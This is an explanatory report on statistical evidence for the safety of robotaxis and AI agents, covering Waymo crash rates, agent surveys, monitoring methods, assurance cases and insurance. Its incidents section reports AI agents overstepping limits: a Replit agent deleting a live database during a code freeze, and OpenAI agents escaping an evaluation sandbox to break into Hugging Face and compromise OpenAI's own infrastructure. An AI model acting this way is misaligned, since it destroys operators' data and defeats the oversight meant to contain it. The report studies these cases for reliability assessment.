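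Koopman also expects the public to judge robotaxis one incident at a time rather than by net statistics. What happened to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, supports his view. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian under a Cruise car, which then dragged her about 20 feet to the kerb, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). A human driver would probably have stopped. Regulators fined Cruise for not being fully truthful about the crash, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

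This way of judging can be poor at saving lives because it ignores the crashes that a machine prevents. But it can expose a dangerous behaviour long before it affects an average. Waymo does not rely on its average alone either. It uses simulation and other tests to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and checks the crash record afterwards.

### Deaths

If nobody had died in a crash with a driverless Waymo, the zero-failure formula would give an upper bound of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, almost the same as the national rate of 1.09 that RAND used. However, the national rate includes freeways and country roads, and it counts deaths, whereas Waymo's data count vehicles involved in crashes.

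The Insurance Institute's data allow a closer comparison. In the four urban areas, excluding freeways, 4,895 human drivers were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in about six fatal crashes by June 2026.

Waymo's cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The driver of that car fled.

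| Fatal crashes involving a Waymo | Upper limit per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.9 |

With two fatal crashes, the upper limit on Waymo's rate is just above the human rate of 2.2, so the data do not quite show that Waymo's rate is lower. A fleet with the human rate would have about a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes over this distance.

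Counting only fatal crashes that were the driver's fault still doesn't settle the comparison. It would remove both deaths from Waymo's count, but it would also remove blameless drivers, such as those hit while waiting at a red light, from the human figure. If half of the human drivers in fatal crashes were blameless, the human rate would fall to 1.1 per 100 million miles. With no at-fault fatal crashes, Waymo's upper limit would also be 1.1.

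It is hard to assign blame from crash reports. A car that brakes for no good reason can help cause a rear-end crash, even if the law blames the driver behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars, but the confidence interval just includes no difference. In Waymo's later data, front-to-rear injury crashes were 48% below the benchmark, while injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes reported between August 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them.

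Waymo has also reconstructed fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars will prevent deaths, but the results depend on Waymo's simulator as well as its software.

### Help from remote staff

A Waymo can abstain in a challenging or unusual situation by contacting a person for help. The person supplies information about the surroundings, and the car uses it to decide what to do. The car still steers and brakes without supervision, because no remote worker could approve those actions in time.

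Waymo's crash record measures the cars and the remote staff together, so a firm that bought the same software without the staff could not rely on that record. Waymo's safety page cites an outside audit that found its remote assistance in line with industry practice, but does not give the number of staff or how often the cars request help.

Those numbers would show how much of the difficult driving depends on people. If the cars needed help once every 100 miles, staff would have answered about 2.7 million requests over the 271.3 million miles. At one request every 10,000 miles, they would have answered about 27,000. The crash rate is the same in both cases, but the first service is far more vulnerable to a staff shortage or a phone network failure.

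A sudden change in conditions can also overwhelm the staff. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for staff to confirm that this was safe. The requests piled up, some cars blocked traffic while they waited, and Waymo suspended its service. The average request rate in normal weeks would not have predicted this, because the power cut affected many cars at once.

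The federal crash data do not separate remote advice from remote driving, in which a person controls the car directly. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report the two separately. They also want every company to report its mileage by month and location. Waymo supports stronger reporting rules.

### Recalls and pauses

Waymo had to correct specific faults despite its cars' low average crash rate. In May 2026 it paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. A recall over construction zones covered almost 3,900 robotaxis, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

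Federal data through that month recorded no Waymo crash in Phoenix connected with freeway construction, so crash data alone would not have shown a problem. The benchmark comparison could not have shown it either, because it covers surface streets and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles.

The failures to stop for school buses were similar, because a car that passes a stopped bus usually hits nobody, and the fault can persist for millions of miles without affecting the injury rate. The consequences could still be terrible, and parents are unlikely to accept a lower overall crash rate as an excuse. Federal investigators are separately examining a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a school and caused minor injuries. Waymo counts such a crash in its statistics like any other pedestrian injury.

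Because the cars in a driverless fleet share software, a single flaw can cause all of them to fail in the same way, whereas a person who misreads a construction sign endangers one car. Shared software also allows one update to repair every car, which is impossible with human drivers.

### Many versions in a few cities

The 271.3 million miles combine many versions of Waymo's software and several years of driving. Waymo defends this by pointing out that splitting the data into smaller groups gives less precise results, and that researchers often pool different manufacturers' systems when they study a technology such as automatic braking. Pooling is sensible for estimating the effect of robotaxis so far, but it doesn't show whether the next version is at least as good as the last, which a buyer or regulator deciding about that version needs to know.

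Waymo's cars now drive enough to show quickly whether a new software version has fewer serious crashes than human drivers. They had covered more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026 and drove about 50 million more by the end of June, as many in three months as in all the years up to 2024. The human benchmark is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a version would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. If the whole fleet ran that version, this would take less than four weeks. The same test for fatal crashes would take about 136 million miles, or eight months, and Waymo would probably have changed the software by then.

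Starting with a few cars would expose fewer people to a new version, but 50 cars would take years to drive as far as the whole fleet does in a month.

Safety results from one city may also not hold in another. The comparison covers five metropolitan areas, none with much snow, but Waymo operates in 11 American cities, according to TechSpot. Waymo's injury reduction was 65% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco, so the average does not describe every city. On 6 October 2026 Waymo announced that a new version of its Ojai vehicle would start carrying passengers within weeks in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas. The safety data end in June, before that version entered service, and include no miles from Las Vegas.

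## AI agents in live use: surveys and incident reports

The public evidence on the AI agents that companies use in software, finance and customer service is mostly surveys, developers' usage data and accounts of single failures. It rarely includes the total amount of work the agents did, so researchers usually cannot calculate a failure rate as they can for Waymo, where they can divide crashes by a known number of miles.

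### How long agents work before a person steps in

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents that already had users. Between April and November 2025 they collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Of these responses, 86 described systems in production or pilot use. They also interviewed 20 teams. Many of the survey results are based on far fewer than 86 answers because respondents could skip any question.

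Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Errors accumulate over a long task, so limiting the number of steps lets a team use an agent that is not reliable enough to work for longer.

Only 31 respondents described how they check outputs. People checked them in 74% of these systems, another language model in 52% and fixed rules in 42%; some systems used more than one method. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review some of the outputs. Two teams sent experts the answers rated with low confidence, along with a random sample of those rated with high confidence. The random sample can reveal wrong answers that the judge rated correct with high confidence.

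Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also restricted their agents by setting the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent could write bug reports but could not change the live system. Fifteen teams had no benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring or comparisons of two versions in live use. Feedback can be slow, and one team that automates insurance approvals learns of some mistakes only when money is lost or a patient's approval is late.

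The 95% confidence interval for the 68% figure, based on 60 answers, runs from 56% to 79%. The interval for the 74% figure, based on 31 answers, runs from 57% to 86%. Sampling is a bigger problem, because the researchers found many respondents through professional networks and companies could refuse to take part. Pan and colleagues say their results should not be treated as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

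### Whether companies are becoming more cautious

The technology news site VentureBeat asks companies whether they let agents change live software based on automated checks alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in August 2026, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents either allowed some such changes or were working to allow them within a year. The 32% who already allowed them did so only for specific low-risk agents or changes.

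The figure was two thirds in June, according to VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), and 75% in July. A news briefing from Renascence covers the July survey.

| Survey | Respondents | Allow unreviewed changes, or are building towards them | Had an agent or AI feature pass internal tests and then fail customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | Two thirds | 50% |
| July | 108 | 75% | 49% |
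| August | 140 | 56% | 61% |

The drop from July to August is unlikely to be due to chance alone. In August, 16% of respondents had no autonomous agents, so the 56% is a share of about 118 people. If the same proportion had none in July, the 75% is a share of about 91. For random samples of these sizes, the 95% confidence interval for a drop of 19 percentage points is about 6 to 32 points.

However, neither sample was random. Each survey drew a different group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to respond. The August group included more people with the final say on AI purchases (53%, up from 44%), but this does not explain the drop. In July, these buyers were more willing than average to allow unreviewed changes, so their larger share should have raised the August figure. Among these buyers, the figure fell from 88% to 61%.

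The June result is a better reason for doubt. The roughly ten-point difference between June and August could easily be sampling error, and the July survey may have attracted an unusually permissive group. Three surveys are too few to establish a trend.

### Why other surveys seem to disagree

Survey results on whether companies let AI act alone can depend on how the question is worded. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies. For each of five kinds of AI, between 54% and 59% said their systems could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. But Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) reports that 77% of respondents said their organisation hesitates to let AI make an operational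 decision without a person's approval.

Both results could be true of the same company, which might let software reset passwords by itself but hesitate to let an agent reconfigure the network. The first survey also covered older kinds of automation, such as programs that copy data between forms.

A third survey, reported in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* (2026), counted decisions instead of companies and found that people verify more than two thirds of agents' decisions. If they verify 70% and a company's agents make a million decisions a year, 300,000 take effect unchecked.

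People may also check less than a formal approval step implies. In the survey of 3,600 decision-makers, 45% believed that their staff used AI output without checking whether it was accurate or suitable.

### How often people intervene

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) analyses the tasks that the company's own researchers gave to coding agents. An AI classifier labelled each task as successful or not, and OpenAI estimated how long the task would have taken a person. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

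Agents finish a smaller share of tasks alone than this figure might suggest, because it leaves out failed tasks. If agents succeeded on 80% of the tasks in this range, fewer than 40% would have succeeded without an intervention. Some interventions may have been unnecessary, so the agents might have finished a few more tasks alone. But OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and probably held back some that they expected an agent to get wrong.

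Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often users interrupt the company's programming agent, Claude Code, during a turn, which runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Users with about ten sessions' experience interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. The more experienced users also let the agent act without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users.

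Anthropic's percentages look much lower than OpenAI's mainly because a turn is much shorter than a task. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. If a task took 20 turns and interruptions were independent, an experienced user would interrupt at least once in 85% of tasks.

Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than errors. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone. Using interruptions to measure failures would therefore count some cases in which the agent did not fail and miss any mistakes that the user overlooked.

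Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours, while even the longest turns in Claude Code rarely exceeded 45 minutes. Anthropic cautions that the two measures are not directly comparable. Users who need more than a 50% success rate also have good reason to grant less autonomy.

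Anthropic examined almost a million individual actions that customers' agents took outside Claude Code. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, but this is an upper limit, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labelled a person as involved when none was. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, which is reassuring for a typical action but still amounts to about 8,000 in the sample.

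### What individual incidents reveal

An AI agent from Replit, a company that sells programming tools, deleted an entire live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Triscritti and Kurtzig, in *The companies cutting humans for AI are about to learn an expensive lesson*, blame the lack of human review, though both run companies that sell AI services involving human experts. To test for this failure, testers would have to tell the agent to leave a system alone, give it the power to change that system and see whether it obeyed. Testing whether it can write working code would not be enough. Only Replit's test records could show whether anyone had tested the agent's obedience in this way.

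Human approval did not prevent a similar loss at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. In February 2026 its founder, Alexey Grigorev, approved a command from Claude Code that he thought would remove duplicate infrastructure. It erased the live system, including two and a half years of work submitted by 100,000 students, according to Tech Trenches' *AI's Announcement Problem*. Amazon support found a hidden copy and recovered the data. Grigorev accepted full responsibility, since the program had done what he approved. To cover his misunderstanding before release, testers would have had to study whether users understand the commands they approve, as well as test the agent itself.

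In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past the barriers around a cybersecurity evaluation of their capabilities and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used for training.

METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. Reporting this as a 58% failure rate would be misleading. The agents were exchanging messages, so their decisions to join were not independent, and the attack was closer to one large failure than to 700 separate ones.

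Testing can also prevent incidents by identifying dangerous behaviour before a model is released. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. An incident database would include the Replit deletion but might omit this failure, because it never affected a customer.

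### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

One incident proves that a failure is possible, but we need to know how much the agent was used to judge whether the incident disproves a guarantee. Suppose a seller guarantees fewer than one destructive action per million tasks, and the agent then deletes a database. If the agent had done 10,000 tasks, the chance of such a failure would have been at most 1% under the guaranteed rate, so the guarantee was probably false. If it had done 10 million tasks, even several such deletions could be consistent with the guarantee.

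The number of failures is uncertain too. Suppose the public knows of 20 deletions by a certain kind of agent. If victims reported every deletion and the agents have done 100 million tasks, the rate is one deletion in five million tasks. If victims reported only a tenth of the deletions and the agents have done a million tasks, the rate is one in 5,000.

VentureBeat's figure for agents that passed tests and then failed customers has the same problem. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before deployment said this had happened at least once in a year. If every company had the same amount of use and the same failure rate, and failures were independent, that figure would fit agents that handle 1,000 cases a year and fail about once in 1,060 cases. It would fit equally well if they handled 100,000 cases a year and failed about once in 106,000. The figure does show that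 passing a company's internal tests often fails to prevent customer-facing errors.

Many companies have no way to count their agents' failures. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals, more than half of whom could not measure whether their agents diagnosed system faults correctly. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* describes a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals. Half had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year, and only 12.5% could consistently trace everything an agent had done. Splunk and Salt Labs ran these surveys, and both belong to companies that sell monitoring or security products and so benefit if customers worry about such gaps.

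The information is also split between companies. A developer such as Anthropic can count the requests to its models, but it cannot reliably group outside customers' requests into complete tasks, and it may never learn how a task ended. A customer may discover that an agent paid the wrong supplier, but does not know how many other companies used the same model without trouble.

### What a report would need to include

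To calculate a failure rate, companies would have to count every task an agent attempted over the same period as the failures. They would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure and how to grade its severity. They would also have to report results separately by type of task and level of access, because an agent that can only read a database cannot delete it.

Each count needs the model version and a description of the program around it. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) cites an October 2026 VentureBeat survey in which 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a live AI system within the past year. Most of the replacements required weeks of additional engineering, so the surrounding program often changed as well. A single annual failure rate for such a system would combine results from at least two models.

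Companies would also have to record when a person stepped in and whether the agent would otherwise have failed. If an agent tries to make ten wrong payments and a clerk stops nine, an incident report would usually describe only the one that went through, but the agent would have made all ten without supervision.

Finally, someone has to look for failures that nobody reported. Suppose an agent completes 100,000 tasks in a month and users report 40 failures, a rate of 0.04%. Reviewers then check a random 1,000 of the other tasks and find three more failures. This suggests about 300 unreported failures and a total rate of 0.34%, more than eight times the reported rate. With only three failures in the sample, the true total could be from about 100 to 900. Checking more tasks would narrow this range.

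## Monitoring after release and the assurance case

When a firm stops checking a model's outputs, it also stops counting the model's errors. While a clerk corrected every invoice, the number of corrections gave the firm an error rate at no extra cost. Without the clerk, the model's error rate could double and the firm might not find out until suppliers complained. In some uses the firm soon learns the right answer anyway, as when a model predicts tomorrow's share price, but in others it learns the answer years later or never. Kotte's monitor can't replace the clerk's checks in those uses, because it needs the true answer to every case.

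Several methods try to estimate performance from what remains, which is the inputs and the model's own outputs.

### Average confidence

The simplest way to estimate a model's accuracy without checking its outputs is to average its confidence scores. Suppose the model reads 500 invoices and is 99% confident about 400 of them and 80% confident about the other 100. The expected number of correct readings is 396 + 80, or 476, so the estimated accuracy is 95.2%. If a later batch of 500 includes 200 of the harder invoices, the estimate falls to 91.4%.

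The method works only if the model is well calibrated at every level of confidence. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024) proved in *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that the estimate is then right on average and becomes more precise as the batch grows. They also showed how to put a range around the estimate by treating each prediction as the toss of a coin with its own bias. In the first batch above, there would be a 95% probability that the number of correct readings is between about 467 and 485.

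They tested the method on simulated predictions that were constructed to be calibrated. As the true accuracy fell from 89.7% to 83.8%, the estimates matched it on average, while a rival method based on a confidence threshold increasingly underestimated it. This confirms the mathematics, but it does not show that a real model stays calibrated when its inputs change. If a new invoice format makes the model wrong half the time but still 99% confident, the estimated accuracy does not change. Two of the four researchers work for NannyML, which makes monitoring software.

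Monitoring a low failure rate also requires very well-calibrated confidence scores. To notice a rise in errors from 0.5% to 1%, the firm needs scores that are accurate on average to well within half a percentage point. Sampling noise alone produced a measured calibration error of 0.63% in the simulated data, which had no real calibration error.

### Disagreement among models

D3M, a method from Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, relies on the fact that many slightly different models could have fitted the same training data. On familiar inputs these models mostly give the same answers, and on unfamiliar ones they tend to disagree. It works in three steps:

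1. Train the model with a final layer that produces a range of plausible scores for each answer instead of a single score. Sampling from this range imitates a group of alternative models.
2. Take many batches of familiar cases. For each batch, record the highest rate at which any of the alternatives disagrees with the main model.
3. Do the same with each new batch in use, and raise an alarm if its highest rate is among the top 10% of the recorded ones.

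The operator can do all of this without knowing the correct answers for the new cases or keeping the training data. The 10% sets the false-alarm rate when nothing has changed. A firm that ran the test daily would therefore get about three false alarms a month.

The researchers proved that, with enough cases, an idealised version of D3M detects harmful shifts and rarely reacts to harmless ones. The proof covers models that choose between two classes, and it assumes the correct answer for any given input stays the same. The idealised version searches all suitable alternative models, whereas D3M samples some and may pick unsuitable ones.

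In three tests where accuracy was known to have fallen, D3M raised the alarm this often:

| New data | Batches of 10 | Batches of 20 | Batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Small photographs from a re-created test set | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The heart results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50. An older method, Detectron, did better in six of the nine comparisons, but it needs the training data and has to retrain models during use.

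Researchers used hospital records to test D3M on harmless and harmful changes in data. A model trained on admissions before 2018 predicted deaths within 14 days about as well in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, its performance dropped and D3M detected the change.

An alarm does not show how far accuracy has fallen, so someone still has to check a sample of outputs. A firm that rents a language model over the internet usually can't use D3M, because it can't retrain the model's final layer.

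### The suitability filter

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for a customer who has unlabelled data and wants to know whether a model will be about as accurate on that data as it was on the developer's test data. The method treats the model as unsuitable unless there is enough evidence otherwise.

The developer first uses a separate set of labelled cases to fit a formula that estimates the chance that each prediction is right. The formula uses twelve signals from the model's outputs, such as the gap between the two highest-scoring answers. The filter averages these estimates separately over the developer's test data and the customer's data. It then applies a non-inferiority test, a statistical method used to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The test assumes that accuracy is lower on the customer's data than on the test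 data by more than an agreed margin. The filter returns "suitable" only if the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

With the usual 5% setting, an unsuitable model has at most a 5% chance of passing, but this guarantee requires the developer to know how far the filter's accuracy estimates are off on both the test data and the customer's data. Suppose the model is 98% accurate on the test data and the filter estimates this correctly. On the customer's invoices, the filter estimates 97.5%, but the true accuracy is 95%. If the allowed drop is one percentage point, the model appears suitable although its accuracy has fallen by three points.

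Pouget and colleagues suggest correcting the margin with a small labelled sample from the customer. But measuring a 95% accuracy to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 labelled cases, and a customer who has them can calculate the accuracy directly. The filter is more useful between such samples, when the customer has new inputs but no labels for them.

The researchers tested the filter on satellite images, online comments and images of cells, without correcting the margin and with no drop in accuracy allowed. The satellite tests included nearly 29,000 experiments. In the 8,400 where accuracy had fallen by more than three points, the filter never returned "suitable". It made some mistakes when the drop was smaller. That is good performance for a classifier with 90% accuracy, but a three-point drop would raise an invoice reader's error rate from 0.5% to 3.5%, which is seven times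 as many errors.

Pouget and colleagues limit their claims to average accuracy in classification and to customers who supply representative data. They exclude safety-critical uses where each case matters.

### A change that no unlabelled data can reveal

Suppose the firm's accountants decide that from 1 January, software subscriptions belong under "services" instead of "equipment". Suppliers still send the same invoices, so the model keeps labelling the subscriptions "equipment" with the same confidence, although that label stopped being correct on 1 January.

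A monitor that uses only inputs and outputs receives identical data whether or not the accountants changed the rule, so it must give the same result in both cases and be wrong in one of them. A better algorithm or a larger batch cannot fix this. Average confidence, D3M and the suitability filter all rely on the assumption that this kind of change has not happened.

In *MLDemon*, Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022) examined when a firm should pay an expert to label cases. Requesting labels only when the inputs appear to have changed is cheap, but it can completely miss a fall in accuracy. Labelling a batch at regular intervals limits the worst-case error if the data change gradually, and *MLDemon* proves that no policy can reduce that error substantially further. Halving the permitted error takes roughly eight times as many labels.

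Their own policy also labels at regular intervals, but it can lengthen the gap when the inputs look stable, after checking that past changes in the inputs predicted changes in accuracy. This check could also miss the problem in the accounting example, because the rule had not changed before. A firm that cares about such changes should keep a fixed minimum of random audits.

### How many outputs to audit

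Suppose the invoice reader normally gets 0.5% of invoices wrong and the firm wants to know if the rate reaches 1%. A clerk checks 1,700 randomly chosen invoices each month. The clerk should find 8.5 errors on average at the normal rate and 17 at the higher one. If the firm investigates whenever there are 14 or more, it has about a 5% chance of a false alarm in a normal month and an 80% chance of noticing the problem in a month when the rate is 1%.

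| Change to detect | Invoices to audit | Errors that trigger an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | About 275 | 4 |
| 0.5% to 1%, with an 80% chance | About 1,700 | 14 |
| 0.5% to 1%, with a 90% chance | About 2,500 | 19 |
| 0.05% to 0.1% | About 17,000 | 14 |

The first and last rows also use an 80% chance of detection, and every row allows about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

At two minutes per invoice, the monthly audit of 1,700 invoices takes 57 hours, while checking all 10,000 of the firm's invoices would take 333 hours. The number to audit barely depends on how many invoices the firm receives, so a company that receives a million a month could run the same audit by checking 0.17% of them. Audits are therefore a much smaller burden for large operators than for small ones.

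A smaller monthly audit delays the discovery. If the clerk checks 425 invoices a month, the firm needs four months to collect 1,700. At the higher error rate, the model would make about 200 extra errors in that time.

The firm also has to choose the alarm level. Factories have long used control charts, which Walter Shewhart pioneered at Bell Labs in the 1920s. These typically raise an alarm at three standard deviations above the normal level, which is 18 errors for 1,700 invoices. At that level, false alarms would occur in only about 0.3% of months, but if the error rate doubled, the firm would notice in only 44% of months.

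These figures assume that the clerk recognises every error. A clerk who misses half of them has to check about twice as many invoices to have the same chance of noticing. Having the clerk read each invoice before seeing the model's answer also helps, since people tend to accept an answer they are shown.

### What an assurance case contains

An audit result is hard to interpret without the test it continues and the conditions it assumes. An assurance case brings these together in a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. In the claims-arguments-evidence version, the author breaks a main claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and gives an argument for why the smaller claims, if true, support the main one.

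The main claim for the invoice reader might be that it sends a wrong amount for fewer than one in 1,000 typed English invoices from existing suppliers.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The error rate was below 0.1% at release | 2,995 test invoices with no wrong amount | A wrong amount that the checker overlooked |
| The test invoices resemble live ones | A comparison of suppliers and formats | Existing suppliers switching to a new invoice layout |
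| The model is the one that was tested | A version number in each payment record | An unannounced update by the seller |
| The firm would notice a serious decline | A monthly audit of random payments | An auditor who copies the model's answers |

The right-hand column is the most useful part for a buyer, because it lists what to watch for after release.

### Burton's four kinds of evidence

Burton bases the argument on how a failure comes about. Gaps in the training data leave a weakness in the model. A particular input exposes the weakness and produces a wrong output, which becomes a failure only if nothing later in the system catches it. Evidence can address any of these links, and he sorts it into four categories:

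- direct measurement of the system's failure rate
- tests of specific weaknesses, such as errors that cluster or small disturbances that change the answer
- measures that catch errors during use, with evidence of the share they catch
- design decisions, such as the choice of training data or a limit on where the system may operate

For a car that must recognise pedestrians, the pattern of errors can matter more than their number. Suppose the camera software misses a pedestrian in 10% of images, and this is dangerous only if it misses the same person five times in a row. If the misses are independent, this happens in one five-image sequence in 100,000. If the software instead misses one pedestrian in ten in every image because of their dark clothing, it happens in one sequence in ten. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so only a test on consecutive images can distinguish them.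 Radar, which works in the dark, could detect many of the pedestrians the camera software misses, but engineers would have to measure how many.

Even with all four kinds of evidence, someone has to infer the failure rate in use from tests that cover only part of that use. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and wants the evidence to make it as small as possible. In 2022 he found that safety engineers had described the structure of assurance cases without saying in detail what evidence would be good enough. Machine-learning researchers had improved individual measurements but had not shown that, taken together, these were enough to establish acceptable safety.

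### Assessing one learned component

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to quantify the safety argument. They start with a safety target for the whole system, such as being at least as safe as the people or conventional machine it replaces. They then analyze what could go wrong and use this to divide the target among the components. A learned classifier's share is a limit on the probability that it misclassifies a randomly chosen input.

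To estimate that probability, they combine two things: how often the classifier is wrong in each small region of possible inputs, and how often inputs from that region occur in use. They call the second the operational profile. The calculation for an imaginary underwater robot with a camera might look like this:

| Water | Share of images | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
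| Murky | 9% | 0.5% | 0.045% |
| Full of silt | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.154% |

Almost two thirds of the errors come from the 1% of images affected by silt. If the robot moves to a harbour where silt affects 3% of images, the overall error rate rises to about 0.35% with no change in the classifier. Dong and colleagues therefore want operators to keep estimating the key quantities during use and update the assurance case.

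The robot may also have a sonar that detects obstacles the camera misses. If the sonar fails 1% of the time, independently of the camera, both fail in about one image in 65,000. But silt might also affect the sonar. If the sonar fails 20% of the time in silt, both fail in about one image in 4,900. An assessor should ask for evidence of independence before accepting the first figure, because this assumption changes the result by a factor of 13.

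### Why more evidence may add little

Littlewood and Strigini warned that people often combine different kinds of evidence informally and become overconfident. A developer might point to a long failure-free test, an experienced team and a method that has worked before, each of which is a reason for trust but may be a weak one.

A successful record supports only a modest claim. Someone who starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed on ten projects out of ten should put the probability of success on the next at 11/12. That leaves about an 8% chance of failure, even if the new project is just like the old ones.

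Combining test results with the developer's record strengthens the claim, but not dramatically. Suppose a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the developer's record is worth as much as another 1,000 failure-free hours. A Bayesian calculation for failure-free testing then gives the program an even chance of lasting another 2,000 hours, compared with 1,000 on the test alone. An aviation requirement might call for a figure hundreds of thousands of times larger.

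Adding a second safety mechanism can support a stronger safety claim than adding a second piece of evidence about the first. If two mechanisms fail independently, each once in 1,000 demands, both fail together once in a million. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s followed this logic. They never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower probability had to use separate protection as well.

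### Who judges the case

Whoever writes an assurance case usually wants the system approved, so the case's value depends on whether someone else can reject it. In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases (assurance cases about safety) before frontier model training continues. A developer that judged its own case would know the system best, but it would also lose out if training stopped.

An outside judge would need access to failed tests as well as successful ones, enough expertise to find missing hazards, and the authority to halt training. The judge would also face a harder problem than the buyer of an invoice reader, because nobody can test the finished model before training ends. The evidence therefore has to come from earlier models and from the barriers that would contain the new one. The assurance case would have to specify which results during training would invalidate it, and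 who would then stop the run.

### Insurance for poor performance

A seller can also back a performance claim with money. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold insurance for this purpose since 2018 under the name aiSure. The seller promises customers a level of performance, and the insurer covers the seller's losses if the model falls short. Armilla, a Canadian company, arranges similar cover with insurers at Lloyd's of London. A performance warranty can pay out when a measured error rate exceeds an agreed limit, whereas ordinary liability insurance usually requires a claim that someone has caused harm.

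Suppose the invoice seller's policy pays $500 for each error above 1% of invoices in a month, up to $100,000. If the model gets 150 of 10,000 invoices wrong, the policy pays $25,000 for 50 of them, and the firm bears the $50,000 cost of the other 100. If a single mistake costs $5 million, the policy pays at most $100,000 towards it.

Payment also depends on how the policy measures errors. If the policy pays whenever a monthly audit of 1,700 invoices finds more than 1% wrong, it would pay in about one month in seven for a model with a true error rate of 0.8%, and would not pay in about one month in four for a model with a true rate of 1.2%.

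A payout compensates for failures but does not make them rarer. An insurer can profit from an unreliable model by charging more than it expects to pay, and money cannot restore the sight of a patient whose eye disease went undetected. A low premium can still be evidence that a model is reliable if the insurer has tested the model and offers generous cover, because the insurer is risking its own money. But an insurer whose payouts are capped at $100,000 has little reason to find out how often a $5 million mistake occurs.

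Insurers also face common-cause failure. One faulty update can make a model fail for every customer on the same day, whereas house fires in different cities are mostly independent. An insurer may therefore limit its total exposure to one model, however good that model's record is.

A customer who wants to claim has to prove that the error rate exceeded the policy's threshold. If nobody has checked a sample of outputs, the model could be failing often enough to justify a claim without anyone knowing.
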